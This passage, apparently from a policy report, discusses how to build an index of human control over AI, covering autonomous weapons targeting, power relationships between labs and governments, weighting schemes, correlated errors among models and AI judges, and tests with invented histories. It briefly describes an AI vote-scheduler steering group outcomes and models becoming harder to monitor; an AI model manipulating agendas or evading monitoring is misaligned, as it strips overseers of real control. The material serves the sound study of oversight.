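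Agenda control is harder to detect. Boudreaux calls it "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. Suppose an AI tool shortlists 10 of 200 job applicants, and an all-human panel chooses among the ten. Every minimal coalition is human, but the panel never sees the other 190 applicants. A coder could ask someone to read a random 38 of the rejected applications. If that reader would have shortlisted two of them, the estimate for all 190 is ten, as many as the AI shortlisted. With so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30, so the coder would want a larger sample before drawing conclusions.

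AI could control an agenda without excluding any option. Suppose three people must choose between plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, plan C wins. If it starts with B against C, plan A wins, and if it starts with A against C, plan B wins. An AI assistant that schedules the votes could therefore produce any of the three results, as long as everyone votes sincerely. Preferences don't often form a cycle like this, but a coder should still find out who sets the order of the votes.

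*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also uses social choice theory, but it models a deployed AI system as the rule that turns people's preferences into a decision, so the AI needs no vote. For example, a city might use AI to turn residents' comments into a draft budget. Coders could reverse the views in the comments on one subject in a trial run and see whether the draft changed. If it didn't, residents would have little control over that part of the budget, even if an all-human council approved it.

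### The pilot and the targeting process

The debate over autonomous weapons offers the best support for scoring processes. There is wide agreement that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says nobody knows what that means in practice. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues for studying autonomous targeting instead of concentrating on autonomous weapons. She draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners, and on courses and exercises she attended.

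NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives, then staff develop and approve targets before choosing a weapon. NATO's political leaders approve broad sets of targets even before the first phase. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. A decision about what to attack may therefore have no direct connection to any particular weapon.

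*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Other people have already approved the target, considered the law and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the area, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the target, and the bomb steers itself by satellite signals. Ekelhof calls this arrangement distributed control. A coder who rated only the pilot's control over the bomb might give a low score, while one who rated the whole process could give a high one.

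A score for the process could also reveal changes that a score for the weapon would miss. Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that defence contractors have built AI software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. If such software chose the compound, the pilot's job would not change.

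The opposing view is that humans must exercise control in each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting this demand at the centre of the debate. Article 36 argues that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without awareness of what is happening, does not exercise substantive control. By that standard, Ekelhof's example may show only that human control was already weak in ordinary bombing missions.

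Relying on the process can also excuse the absence of people at the end of it. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that states may lawfully use weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that the state follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. But a commander who approves a target at noon cannot know that a family will take shelter there at 8 p.m. Coders should record how long before the strike someone last checked the target and could still cancel the strike, because a score based on how many people took part would not change if that interval grew from ten minutes to six hours.

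Ekelhof warns that careless use of these technologies could cause an unacceptable loss of control, and she thinks meaningful human control could still help set the threshold for acceptable conduct. Her argument is therefore compatible with both scoring the whole process and setting a minimum for the attack itself.

Diplomats are considering rules for both weapons and their use. *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group CCW GGE on LAWS, tells states not to acquire autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except a few for training and countermeasures. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves a coder to decide what each context requires. In November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. That same week, the 128 states in the relevant UN convention failed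 to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

### Power as a relationship

For Kim and colleagues, power is a relation between two actors: A has power over B if what A wants affects what B does, in the direction A wants. They write this as A → B and describe it by six dimensions:

- bases: the resources A can use, such as data or money
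- means: how A uses them, for example by passing a law
- scope: the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- degree: how far A changes the chance that B acts in each of those ways
- cost to A: what it costs A to influence B
- cost to B: what it costs B to comply

Suppose a benefits agency asks its software supplier to change how the product ranks cases, and the request raises the chance of the change from 5 to 35 per cent. The degree is 0.30. If the supplier wants the agency to accept a new version and can raise the chance of that from 20 to 90 per cent, the degree in the other direction is 0.70. Separate scores for the agency and the supplier could easily fail to show this imbalance.

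Kim and colleagues call it "futile" to develop one absolute measure of an actor's power over many others. A technology company might strongly influence which research a university does but have little effect on which laws a government passes. Dimensions of power may not be comparable either, since one actor may have more money while another has more legal powers. Yet they also plan to combine each actor's relationships into an overall profile. This is reasonable if the profile keeps the dimensions apart, but averaging a degree of power of 0.9 over research with one of 0.1 over legislation would give 0.5, which misstates both.

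The proposal needs several changes before it could measure human control over AI. It covers power between groups of people but excludes the power of algorithms. It might therefore record a lab's power over its users accurately without showing whether the lab can correct its own model. A designer could add AI systems as actors, because a coder can estimate how much a system changes someone's behaviour without deciding whether the system wants anything.

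Kim and colleagues also concentrate on power that actors exercise, whereas human control is an ability that people may never need to use. A supplier's ability to withdraw its model from a ministry, if never used, would appear mainly in the list of the supplier's resources. They describe the cost to B inconsistently, as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. The cost of refusing is more useful for scoring human control. A minister can easily agree to a supplier's new terms, but refusing them might delay payments to two million families.

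### Choosing the experts

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the actors and indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before each new round. The rounds continue until the answers are stable. The organisers would begin with people they know, ask them to suggest others, and then fill gaps through professional networks and public calls. If most recruits came from large technology companies, for example, the organisers would look for more from small ones. Anonymity matters because some participants have power over others. For instance, a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous engineer in person.

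This is a sensible way to design the index but would be a poor way to score it. V-Dem's coders work alone. If they saw each other's answers before giving their own, some of their agreement would come from copying, and the measurement model would make the uncertainty range too narrow.

### Can experts compare labs with governments?

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, partly tests whether experts can judge such relationships. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports 362 responses, collected between April and June, about the world in 2035. In its July summary, CFR concludes that power is already shifting from states to AI labs. Of the respondents, 75 per cent expect non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 per cent expect frontier labs to be the most powerful non-state actors.

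But the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, had no question on whether labs would have more power than governments overall. Respondents could choose between the two only on narrower points, such as who is most likely to set global AI standards. The question about leverage over states grouped firms with civil society organisations, armed groups and criminal networks. A separate question asked which type of non-state actor would gain the most leverage, not which would have the most power. If 75 per cent gave one answer and 70 per cent the other, at least 45 per cent gave both, but even those respondents could have believed that governments would remain far stronger than labs.

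CFR also notes that the heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the executives' access is a means of influence, but it doesn't show that any government acted differently because of it. The judge's order that made Character Technologies name who was backing its buyer is better evidence about a relationship, because it changed what the company did.

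The respondents split sharply over who will be able to build frontier AI. Brandt and Segal report that 46 per cent expected only a few actors to have this ability and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens, while just 10 per cent answered near the midpoint. A model that assumes one true level, as V-Dem's does, might put its best estimate where few experts did. Brandt and Segal suggest that some respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently, which anchoring vignettes could reveal. Vignettes would not help if the respondents disagreed about how the technology will develop.

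The panel was also better suited to judging governments than labs. Of those who answered, 73 per cent rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 per cent did so for technical developments in AI. And 84 per cent were based in North America. Forecasting 2035 is harder than judging this year, so the survey doesn't prove that experts would fail at judging this year. For a fairer test, the designer could choose past disputes between labs and governments, ask coders which side got its way and what it gave up, and compare their answers with records that became public later.

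### How many relationships there are

With *n* actors there are *n*(*n* − 1) directed pairs, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These make only 12 pairs, but the groups are broad, and the technology sector includes both giant corporations and start-ups. Twenty named actors would make 380 pairs. If five coders rated each pair on six dimensions, the index would need 11,400 ratings a year, compared with 600 if they answered six questions about each actor.

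The designer could reduce the number of pairs by scoring only the relationships that matter for the index's purpose. For example, there are 48 directed pairs between four labs and six governments. Pairs also make it easier to compare coders. If people who know a lab and people who know a government both rate the relationship between the two, the designer can see whether each group favours the side it knows better.

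Using the same tests as for the other units, a designer might give these marks:

| Test | Decision process | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2: A coder can name the people whose votes or approval a decision needs | 1: Either party can act, but nobody governs the relationship itself |
| Boundary | 1: The index must say which earlier steps count, such as drawing up the options | 1: The index must name organisations instead of broad groups |
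| Persistence | 2: Processes such as hiring outlast the tools people use in them | 1: If one of 20 actors disappears, 38 pairs end with it |
| Evidence | 1: Voting rules are often public, but coders need trials to see who shapes the options | 1: Private threats and favours leave few records |
| Differences | Blank: Similar committees may use AI differently, so the designer needs trial scores | Blank: Power may vary by type of behaviour, so the designer needs trial scores |
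| Shared coders | 1: Few specialists know several processes from the inside | 2: Someone who knows one actor can rate all its pairs |
| Combination | 1: Counts of decisions could serve as weights, but one process may supply another's options | 0: The dimensions have no common scale |

### Decisions that bypass the process, and pressure nobody intends

A process can keep a high score while it loses importance. Suppose an all-human hospital committee rules on 500 difficult cases a year, and the hospital then lets software settle the ones it classes as routine. If only 50 cases still reach the committee, its score could even rise, because members may have more time for each case and make better decisions. Coders would notice the loss only if the index counted the sorting of cases as part of the process.

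Relationship scores have a different gap. Each of the rival armies pushes the other to decide faster, although neither wants this. Kim and colleagues count influence as power only when it goes in the direction the influencer wants, so neither army has power over the other in this respect. Coders could rate the relationship correctly in both directions and still leave out the rivalry that took away the officers' time.

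## Combining scores across levels

Coders can rate a single deployment or hiring process fairly well, but many people who would use an index want to know about a whole sector or country. If the index keeps its units modular, its designer can combine the scores for small units into scores for larger ones. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give each unit, and different weights can lead to quite different conclusions from the same scores.

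### Four averages of the same countries

V-Dem's liberal democracy scores run from 0 to 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, average them in four ways and ask when the world was last at its 2025 level:

| Weight | The 2025 level matches | Peak | Fall since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equal | 1995 | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| Population | 1978 | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
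| Territory | 1989 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GDP | No year in the past half-century before this decline | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% |

The country average describes a typical government and counts Timor-Leste as much as India. Weighting by population better reflects the government a typical person lives under, and weighting by GDP shows how much of the world's economic power lies in democracies. Calculating from their peaks puts the country average at about 0.37 now and the GDP-weighted average at about 0.38. In 2000, the GDP-weighted average was 0.60, far above any level the country average has reached. Comparing the two shows that the large economies have lost nearly all of a big lead, which neither average shows alone.

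Weighting also lets one large unit move the combined score. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in the GDP-weighted average between 2024 and 2025 to the United States. In East Asia and the Pacific, the country average has been fairly steady since the mid-2000s, while the population-weighted average is back to its 1998 level. Small states such as Fiji have become more democratic and large ones such as Indonesia less so.

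### Choosing a weight for AI

An index that weighted all AI deployments equally would count a tool used in one clinic as much as a tool that handles a whole country's benefits. The average would describe how a typical deployer behaves, but it would be a poor measure of how much control people have over decisions.

Weighting by decisions is better for that purpose, though the designer needs a rule for what counts as a decision, since an agent that books a trip might make one or 50. Many trivial decisions can also outweigh a few grave ones. Imagine a spam filter that sorts 990,000 messages a day and scores 0.3 for control, and a benefits tool that handles 10,000 cases a day and scores 0.8. Their decision-weighted average is 0.305. If a typical mistake costs 10 cents for a message and $300 for a benefits case, weighting by the money at stake instead gives 0.784.

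Weighting systems by their number of users is the nearest equivalent to V-Dem's population weights. This works reasonably well for chatbots but badly for MiCARA, because caseworkers use it, while the applicants, who have the most to lose, do not. Weighting by the number of people a system affects would avoid this problem.

Weighting deployments by computing power is roughly like weighting countries by GDP. Computing power shows where AI capacity is, and suppliers already meter it, but it measures the resources a deployment uses rather than the consequences of its decisions. If an engineer got a deployment to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the deployment would lose about nine-tenths of its weight while still deciding the same cases.

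Stakes matter most and are the hardest to agree on. Measuring them in money understates harm to poor people, since $300 may be several weeks' food for one family and very little to a bank. A reasonable main weight would be the number of people affected multiplied by a published grade for how badly a mistake could hurt them. The index should also report averages that use other weights, as V-Dem does. V-Dem's four averages have all declined, so the decline does not depend on which of those weights is used.

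### When every score rises and the total falls

The weights change from year to year. A population-weighted average of democracy can fall even when no country becomes less democratic, because the populations of less democratic countries grow faster. A firm can move most of its decisions from one AI system to another within months, so the designer needs to separate changes within deployments from the movement of decisions between them.

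The combined score is

C = Σ *s*·*c*,

where *c* is a deployment's control score, *s* is its share of all decisions, and Σ means adding up over every deployment. A year later, the share has gone from *s*₀ to *s*₀ + Δ*s* and the score from *c*₀ to *c*₀ + Δ*c*. The deployment's new contribution is therefore

(*s*₀ + Δ*s*)(*c*₀ + Δ*c*) = *s*₀*c*₀ + *s*₀Δ*c* + Δ*s*·*c*₀ + Δ*s*·Δ*c*.

Subtracting the old contribution, *s*₀*c*₀, and adding up over all deployments leaves

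ΔC = Σ *s*₀Δ*c* + Σ Δ*s*·*c*₀ + Σ Δ*s*·Δ*c*.

The within effect, Σ *s*₀Δ*c*, is how much the combined score would have changed if every deployment had kept its share of decisions. The reallocation effect, Σ Δ*s*·*c*₀, is how much it would have changed if every deployment had kept its score. The cross effect, Σ Δ*s*·Δ*c*, is positive when decisions move towards deployments whose control is improving.

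Economists developed this kind of split to study factories. In *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) examined whether American industries became more productive because plants improved or because output moved to the better ones. Both mattered, and the movement of output was very important. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan later separated out the cross effect, which the original version had included in reallocation.

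In the following example, closely supervised deployments account for 80 per cent of decisions at the start and 40 per cent at the end. Lightly supervised deployments account for the rest. Control improves in both groups.

| | Closely supervised | Lightly supervised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 80% → 40% | 20% → 60% | 100% |
| Control score | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.800 → 0.638 |
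| Within effect | +0.016 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| Reallocation effect | −0.360 | +0.160 | −0.200 |
| Cross effect | −0.008 | +0.020 | +0.012 |

The total falls by 0.162 although both scores rise. Every deployer could truthfully report progress, and an index that took the unweighted average of the two groups would also rise, from 0.650 to 0.685.

The same effect appears in real data, in the opposite direction. Foster and colleagues note that American manufacturing productivity grew modestly between 1977 and 1982 even though the within-plant contribution was negative. Productivity within plants was on the whole falling during a slump, but the less productive plants were shrinking or closing.

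### Where the decisions came from

Shares alone don't show whether people lost control over any decisions. Suppose the closely supervised deployments in the example made 800 decisions a day throughout, while the lightly supervised ones grew from 200 a day to 1,200. These counts give the shares in the table, but no decision moved from one group to the other.

If nobody made the extra 1,000 decisions before, people have gained a lightly controlled service without losing any control. But if caseworkers used to make those decisions without AI, people have lost more control than the table shows. If the caseworkers' decisions are scored at 1.0, the starting score would be 0.90 instead of 0.80, and the fall would be 0.262. Coders should therefore record, where possible, who made the decisions before each deployment began.

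New and closed deployments need their own terms. In Foster and colleagues' method, a new unit adds its share multiplied by the gap between its score and the old average. If the average was 0.8 and a new deployment takes 10 per cent of decisions with a score of 0.3, it contributes 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.05. Closing a below-average deployment raises the total in the same way. These terms grow with the length of the comparison. In the American data, plants that closed accounted for about 2 per cent of employment over one year and 28 per cent over ten. AI deployments open and close faster than factories, so openings and closures might account for most of the change even in a two-year comparison.

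There is more than one defensible way to make the split. Averaging the old and new shares, and the old and new scores, removes the cross effect and gives a reallocation effect of −0.194 in the example. Baily and colleagues' original version gives −0.188. Similarly, in their work on productivity, Foster, Grim and colleagues found a significant contribution from reallocation with every method they tried, though its size varied.

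Averaging the shares is safer when the decision counts are unreliable. Suppose a faulty log counts some of an agency's decisions twice in one year, and coders rate the agency partly on how many reviews it carries out per decision. The agency's share will look too high and its score too low, which creates a spurious negative cross effect. Using average shares reduces this error.

### Average, product or lowest score

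Besides combining scores for different units, a designer must combine scores for different qualities of the same unit, such as how well people can direct, correct and stop one deployment. Averaging the scores implies that these qualities can replace one another, so that being able to direct a system well makes up for being unable to stop it. Multiplying them implies that every quality is necessary and that the value of each depends on how much of the others is present. Taking the lowest score implies that control is only as strong as its weakest quality.

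V-Dem compromises. Its electoral democracy index combines five qualities of a country, and Coppedge and colleagues give the formula as

½ × (product of the five scores) + ½ × (weighted average of the five scores).

In the average, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression count for a quarter each, and elected officials and suffrage for an eighth each. The product reflects the fact that a vote is worth little if the opposition can't run for office, while the average lets other freedoms partly make up for a missing one. For example, Switzerland denied women the vote in national elections until 1971, but its people could protest and read independent newspapers, unlike Italians under Mussolini.

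Two invented deployments show how much the rule can matter:

| | Direct | Correct | Stop | Average | Product | Lowest | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deployment B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

A ranks ahead when the scores are averaged and behind under every other method. Which ranking is right depends on whether people can undo the deployment's mistakes. If A pays benefits, the agency can repay anyone it underpaid, so the ability to correct errors partly makes up for the inability to stop the system. If A selects military targets, correcting errors afterward doesn't make up for that inability, and the lowest score is the better guide.

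The choice of formula matters little for democracy scores. V-Dem's formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure average and a pure product, because countries with clean elections also tend to have free newspapers. Nobody knows whether the parts of human control are correlated in this way. There is some evidence that they aren't in AI models, which may be getting better at accepting correction while becoming harder to monitor. The designer should compute trial scores under all the rules and publish the parts separately if the rankings differ.

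The product also shrinks as the designer adds questions. Three scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.51 and five to 0.33, so expanding an index from three questions to five could lower its score sharply even if control hadn't changed.

An average is the right way to combine scores from deployments that handle different people's cases. Multiplying them would give a meaningless figure, since 100 deployments that each score 0.95 would get a combined score below 0.01. The lowest score is more useful when any one unit can do the damage by itself, for example when ten AI agents can all move money out of the same account.

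### Reading a combined score backwards

Judging a deployment by its country's average score is a mistake, though readers of a combined score will be tempted to make it. Sociologists call this the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe groups.

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration. It used the 1930 US census to compare literacy among foreign-born and native-born people. About 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. But when Robinson correlated each state's percentage of foreign-born people with its percentage of illiterate people, the result was −0.526. With nine large regions instead of states, it was −0.619. Someone with only the regional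 figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than everyone else. The likely explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in places where most other people could read.

The size of the unit changed the strength of the correlation even when the sign stayed the same. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions. Robinson showed that the correlation for states need not match the one for individuals, because a state's percentages depend only on its totals, and many different patterns among its people add up to the same totals.

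Comparing countries' scores for human control can lead to the same mistake. Suppose AI agents make up 60 per cent of deployments in one country, where agents score 0.6 and other systems 0.8. In a second country, agents make up 20 per cent of deployments and score 0.3, while other systems score 0.5. The national averages are 0.68 and 0.46, so the country with more agents has more human control. Agents score 0.2 lower than other systems in both countries, but a minister comparing the national averages could easily conclude that agents improve control. The first country's average might be higher because it has better regulators.

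A national score would also be a poor guide to the score of a single deployment. If the standard deviation is 0.10 between countries' averages and 0.25 between deployments within a country, the country accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation. In a country that scores 0.65, about a third of deployments would score below 0.4 or above 0.9. An official who is asked about a particular benefits tool therefore can't answer by citing the national figure.

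Some facts about control exist only at the higher level, so smaller units do not always give more accurate scores. Data on single deployments cannot show whether a country's courts can ban one, or whether there are enough trained caseworkers for 30 agencies to hire at once. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* similarly criticises epidemiologists for assuming that associations between individuals are inherently better evidence than those between groups.

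### Systems that fail together

An average also hides whether the same people suffer from every system's mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three employers and ten excellent candidates. Each employer wrongly rejects two, so the average error rate is 20 per cent whichever candidates they reject. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no candidate is rejected more than once, everyone gets at least two offers.

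Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three competing systems for each task. In a test on spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Joint failures were more common than independence predicts in all 11 datasets.

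Improvements rarely helped the people whom every system failed. When Amazon's tool for judging the tone of reviews improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 errors on one dataset, but none that both rivals had also made. Across all the improvements studied, such shared errors made up 27 per cent of the errors available to fix but only 10 per cent of the gains. Scores for every system could therefore rise for years without helping these people. They lose control even if each system has a decent score, because they can't use the usual remedy for a bad decision, which is to go to someone else.

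In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models and found that they share errors too. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market where 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair, since good recruiters ought to agree about who is unqualified, but it shows how little protection 20 separate employers may offer.

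This matters for oversight because agencies may use one AI model to check another. Two checks that each catch 80 per cent of errors will together catch 96 per cent if they fail independently, and only 80 per cent if they miss the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with the formula

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of AI judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each. With a correlation of 0.21, the ten carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, with a correlation of 0.56, were worth only 1.4. Those three were still right more than 90 per cent of the time on the same test, so the finding doesn't make them bad judges. It means that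 agreement between them adds little to the word of one.

Correlations between pairs of systems can still miss the worst case, in which every system fails the same person. Suppose three systems each wrongly refuse two of four applicants, and any two systems have exactly one refusal in common. All three might refuse the same applicant, with each also refusing one other person alone. Or three applicants might each be refused by two systems, with nobody refused by all three. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics questions, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The result rests on only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

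*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the main objection to this research. Models may give the same wrong answer because a question is hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest question on an exam without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares would look like a hard question. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when they were the only ones in the sample, but the correlation appeared once more varied models were added. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models share blind spots or the questions are hard.

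The dispute is about causes, but someone whom every system has refused has no other option, whatever the cause. An index can report how often all the available systems fail the same person without explaining why. Human reviewers can also check a sample of those cases. If the reviewers easily get them right, as Toups and colleagues did with the images their systems got wrong, the difficulty of the cases is a weak explanation for the failures.

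### What shared suppliers do to an average

Rival models can make correlated errors, but many deployments run on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent and warns that a flaw at one of them could spread quickly to everything built on its models. It also notes that each company keeps several families of models with different weaknesses, which limits the damage. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that a firm cannot see how much its whole sector depends on a few models, or fix that dependence with its own controls.

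A ministry with a second supplier can carry on if one company's service goes down, but a second supplier helps less with blind spots that models share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. Chen found that models from the same provider were only slightly more correlated than models from different providers.

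The combined score should come with a figure for this dependence. One simple way to get it is to recalculate the average as if the largest supplier had withdrawn. Suppose deployments score 0.7 on average and half of all decisions depend on one supplier. If that supplier left, agencies would have to accept whatever replacement they could find, and control over those decisions would fall to 0.2. The average would drop to 0.45. A sector with ten equal suppliers and the same scores would drop only to 0.65, a difference that readers couldn't see from the 0.7 average alone.

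### Carrying uncertainty upward

Each score comes with a range, and the combined score needs one too, because combining only the best estimates would make the result look more certain than the ratings behind it. V-Dem's method is easy to copy. For each part of an index, Coppedge and colleagues take 900 random draws from the values that the coders' ratings make plausible. They put each set of draws through the formula to get 900 versions of the index, then report the median with the usual 68 per cent interval.

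For AI, the draws should include the weights. V-Dem treats some inputs as exact, such as the percentage of people with the right to vote, but nobody knows AI systems' shares of decisions that well. In the example where the total fell to 0.638, the lightly supervised deployments ended with 60 per cent of decisions. If the true share could be anything from 50 to 70 per cent, the combined score could range from 0.685 down to 0.591, even if the coders had rated both groups perfectly.

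Errors that coders share are more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove them. Take 400 deployments whose scores each have an error of typical size 0.05. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 0.0025. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, perhaps because many coders read the same optimistic trade press, it becomes

0.05 × √((1 + 399 × 0.1) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.016,

more than six times as large. Coding another 4,000 deployments would barely reduce it. Hossain and colleagues' formula also applies to the coders of a single deployment. Five coders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and the interval should be correspondingly wide.

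A coder's harshness cancels out when the index measures change, as long as it stays constant, but a gradual drift in her standards doesn't. The best check for drift is to have coders rate old anchoring vignettes again, since a coder who now rates the same invented case more generously has changed her standard.

Even with a careful index, confirming a decline may take years. V-Dem's country average peaked in 2012, and the fall since then became statistically significant only in 2020.

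### When to publish no combined score

Scores for a model, a deployment and a country should never be averaged together. If a model scores 0.7 for accepting correction, a deployment scores 0.3 for supervision and a country scores 0.9 for its courts, the average of 0.63 doesn't measure anything. Scores for different people's control, such as a government's and its citizens', should never be averaged together either.

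The designer should also hold back a combined score if it rises under one reasonable weighting and falls under another. In the earlier example, the score fell sharply when weighted by decisions but rose when both groups counted equally. The decision shares were known, so the fall was the better answer to a question about decisions. Without reliable counts, the designer should publish only the two groups' scores and say that the total could have gone either way.

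Missing units need a similar check. Suppose coders have rated deployments that make 60 per cent of a sector's decisions, with an average of 0.7. The rest could score anything from 0 to 1, so the sector's true average is between 0.42 and 0.82. Evidence about the missing deployments can narrow that range, for instance if a regulator inspects a random sample of them. Without such evidence, we can't conclude from a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 among the rated deployments that human control has declined across the sector.

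## Testing a design for the losses it would miss

An index can rate every unit in a sector and still miss a decline in human control if its questions are about something that hasn't changed. The designer can test for this before coding starts by inventing declines and checking whether coders notice them.

### How to run the test

The test uses invented histories, which work like long anchoring vignettes told in yearly instalments.

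1. Write a history of about ten years in which people lose control, and note privately how much control they have each year.
2. Write a version for each unit that contains only what its coders could find out. Coders of the model get test results, for example, and coders of the country get laws and court rulings.
3. Give each unit its own five coders, because anyone who had read the deployment's version would know what to look for in the country's.
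4. Hand out one instalment at a time, so that nobody can read the ending back into the early years.
5. Record the first year in which the score has moved by more than twice the uncertainty of the change, and count how long that is after the decline began.
6. Include a history in which nobody loses any control. Otherwise, coders will learn to expect a decline.

With three histories, ten questions and 11 instalments, each of the 25 coders would give 330 answers, most of them the same as the year before. That is about a day's work. If a group misses a loss, its coders should score the history again with all the facts. If they still miss it, the unit or the questions are wrong. If they now find it, the index needs better evidence.

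### Reviewers who can no longer use their veto

In the first history, 40 caseworkers review an AI model's refusals of benefits. All of them used to decide cases themselves, and they catch 80 per cent of wrong refusals. Four of them leave each year, and their replacements, who have never decided a case without the model, catch only 20 per cent. The share of wrong refusals the office catches therefore falls by six points a year, to 20 per cent after ten years. Everyone keeps the right to overrule the model and the time to do so. If five in every 100 refusals are wrong, the caseworkers catch four of them at the start and one at the end. Agencies across the country go through the same change.

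The model's score stays the same because the model does. The developer's score doesn't move either, since its executives can still withdraw the model.

Coders scoring the deployment would give full marks throughout, and so miss the loss, if they looked only at the rules. In the logs, caseworkers overrule 4 per cent of refusals at first and 1 per cent at the end, but a better model could produce the same fall. If caseworkers in the history without a loss stay just as skilled while the share of wrong refusals drops from 5 to 1.25 per cent, overrules would again fall from 4 to 1 per cent. Coders who treated that fall as a warning would catch the real loss but also raise a false alarm in the history without one.

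Planting invented cases among the real ones makes it possible to tell the two histories apart. With 40 wrong and 40 correct refusals a year, the change between two years' results has an uncertainty of about 0.12, so the fall would typically pass twice that uncertainty in year 5.

If each yearly score for the sector has an uncertainty of 0.05, a change has to exceed 0.14 to be detected. The relevant question, one of three, is whether people could take the work back within a year. A one-point drop on its 0-to-4 scale lowers the average by 0.08, which is too little to detect, while a two-point drop lowers it by 0.17, which is enough. Coders might score it 4 at first and 2 once most caseworkers have never worked without the model, which happens in year 6.

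The country's laws don't change. Four times as many people are wrongly refused, so appeals may rise and a court may step in. Coders would take that as a sign of strong institutions, so the country's score could go up while its caseworkers lose control.

### Thirty agencies with one supplier

The second history starts with 30 agencies and ten suppliers, each serving three agencies. Every year, three more agencies move to the same supplier because it is cheaper. After nine years, it serves all 30. Each agency could still switch its system off and hire temporary caseworkers, but there are only enough caseworkers for a few agencies to do this at once.

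The scores for the 30 deployments and for the model stay the same. The supplier's score might rise, because its executives can now stop the systems in 30 agencies with one order. In year 5, once the supplier served more than half the agencies, coders scoring the sector would probably lower their answer to 2 on the question about taking the work back.

Coders might score the country on six questions, including whether it could carry on if a supplier withdrew. The answer to that question would have to fall from 4 to 0 before the average moved by more than 0.14. Losing control of benefits might not lower it that far, because benefits are only one of a government's services. The index could publish that answer separately, which would show the change sooner.

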